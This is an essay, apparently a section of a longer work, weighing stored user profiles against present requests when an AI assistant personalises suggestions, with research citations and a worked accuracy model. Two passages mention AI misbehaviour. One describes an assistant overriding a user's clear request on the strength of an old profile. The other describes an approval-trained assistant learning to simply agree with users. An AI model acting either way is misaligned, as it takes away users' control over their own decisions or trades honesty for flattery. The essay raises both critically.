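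The best argument for inferring values from a profile is that a single request is a small and noisy sample of what someone wants, because people act on impulse and rarely mention everything that matters to them. A long record averages out passing moods and gives an agent something to rely on when it can't ask the user. If someone has turned down every expensive restaurant for three years and then asks for one, a good friend would at least mention the price.

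But that argument needs a record that covers more than one kind of situation. A profile based only on the dinners from March shows what the user values when they have no salary. Even an accurate record describes only the past. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) notes that a system learning only from historical preferences gives all the weight to a user's past selves and none to their future ones. The paper also raises the concern that an assistant which holds people to their present values could keep them from experiences that would change those values. For example, someone whose assistant never suggests expensive restaurants may never find out that they like them.

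The present request should outweigh the profile because the user knows more about their situation and has the right to decide how to spend their own money and evening. They know that they have a new job and whom they are taking to dinner, while the profile may include neither fact. An assistant that overrules a clear request because of an old pattern makes it harder for people to change, and they may not notice that it has done so.

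What people want in the moment can also be a poor guide to their values. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that hunger, arousal and scarcity change what people want, and that people often plan to wait for a larger reward but then take the smaller one. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) uses a test that lowers an assistant's score for giving in to an immediate preference that conflicts with the user's long-term goal, for instance by offering an easier alternative that undermines that goal.

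User satisfaction with the answers doesn't settle whether the assistant inferred the user's values correctly, either. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2025) had 1,000 people talk to assistants with different opinions. Participants preferred the assistants that shared their opinions and found them more competent and trustworthy, so an assistant that learned only from approval would learn to agree with its users.

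People can disapprove of their own impulses, which is an argument for relying on their considered views instead. Many would rather have help with a savings plan they endorse than with tonight's craving. Kanwal and Tran want AI systems to support changes in people's preferences that those people would endorse on reflection. Reflection can also help people find out what they want. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) cites consumer research in which prompting people to think about trade-offs made their stated preferences more stable.

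An assistant rarely has a considered view from the user to consult. It can ask, but as Kanwal and Tran note, the way someone asks about a preference helps shape the answer. It can also guess what the user would conclude, but this is still value inference, and it gives the assistant more power to overrule the user with less evidence to check the guess against.

A person's values can be an unreliable guide to their decisions. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) measured the values of 121 people with a questionnaire and worked out which side of each of eight everyday dilemmas those values favoured. Each participant then saw three AI advisers. One recommended that side for reasons that matched the person's values, one recommended it for other reasons, and one appealed to the person's values but recommended the opposite side. The adviser that recommended the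 opposite side was the most popular, with 40% of the choices.

Perhaps people like advice that takes their values seriously and still challenges them, or perhaps many never favoured the decision the researchers derived from the questionnaire. Someone who puts family first may take a promotion to support their children, for example. Park and colleagues did not build the advisers from the participants' own decisions, so the popularity of the opposite advice doesn't show which explanation is right. Both explanations are reasons not to treat a correct list of someone's values as a guide to what they would decide.

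Participants were also more cautious when the adviser had more power. For new tasks, they rejected all three advisers 12% of the time if the adviser would only be consulted, and 38% of the time if it would act on their behalf.

For the restaurant, the assistant should follow the request, because it is clear, the stakes are modest, and it reflects a change that isn't in the profile. The assistant should briefly mention the savings plan, because the user stated it themselves and may have forgotten it. "User is budget-conscious" should get less weight than either, and would be useful mainly if the user had asked for a restaurant without indicating a price. With the two job offers, the user has made no request that settles the question and a wrong guess could be harmful, so the assistant should explain the trade-off and ask.

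### Is a rough profile better than none?

Defenders of memory can reply that an imperfect profile may still serve people better than none. The choice model allows a rough test. Suppose an assistant suggests one meal at a time, either cheap or expensive, and a suggestion succeeds if the user would have chosen that kind. With no profile, the assistant suggests both kinds equally often and succeeds half the time. With "User is budget-conscious", it always suggests a cheap meal.

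For the user with a θ of −0.5, relying on the overgeneralized entry succeeds 88% of the time while money is short and 38% of the time afterwards. If the user is out of work for four months of the year, the overall rate is 55%, which is better than having no profile. If the user is out of work for only one month, the rate is 42%, which is worse. The break-even point is about three months.

Some people with the same entry really are thrifty, and for someone with a θ of 2, the entry works 88% of the time all year. If everyone else with the entry was out of work for only one month, it would still help on average as long as more than about 17% of the people who have it were thrifty. That is a strong argument for using rough profiles to suggest dinners, where a bad suggestion wastes a few seconds.

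The average is a weaker argument for storing the entry in that form. An assistant that also knew when the user was short of money could suggest cheap meals in those months and expensive ones in the others. If the user were out of work for four months, it would succeed 71% of the time. The average also treats every mistake as equally serious, which makes sense for recipes but not for careers or payments.

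Shimizu and colleagues found support for rough profiles, within limits. A simple model trained on a person's own purchase decisions predicted that person's other decisions better than one trained on everybody else's. With 30 to 40 decisions, it correctly predicted whether the typical participant would allow an automatic purchase about 79% of the time. But when the researchers used one participant's decisions about clothes to predict the same person's decisions about hotels, and the reverse, accuracy fell from 83% to 91% within either area to 31% to 32% across them, about the same as random guessing among three answers.
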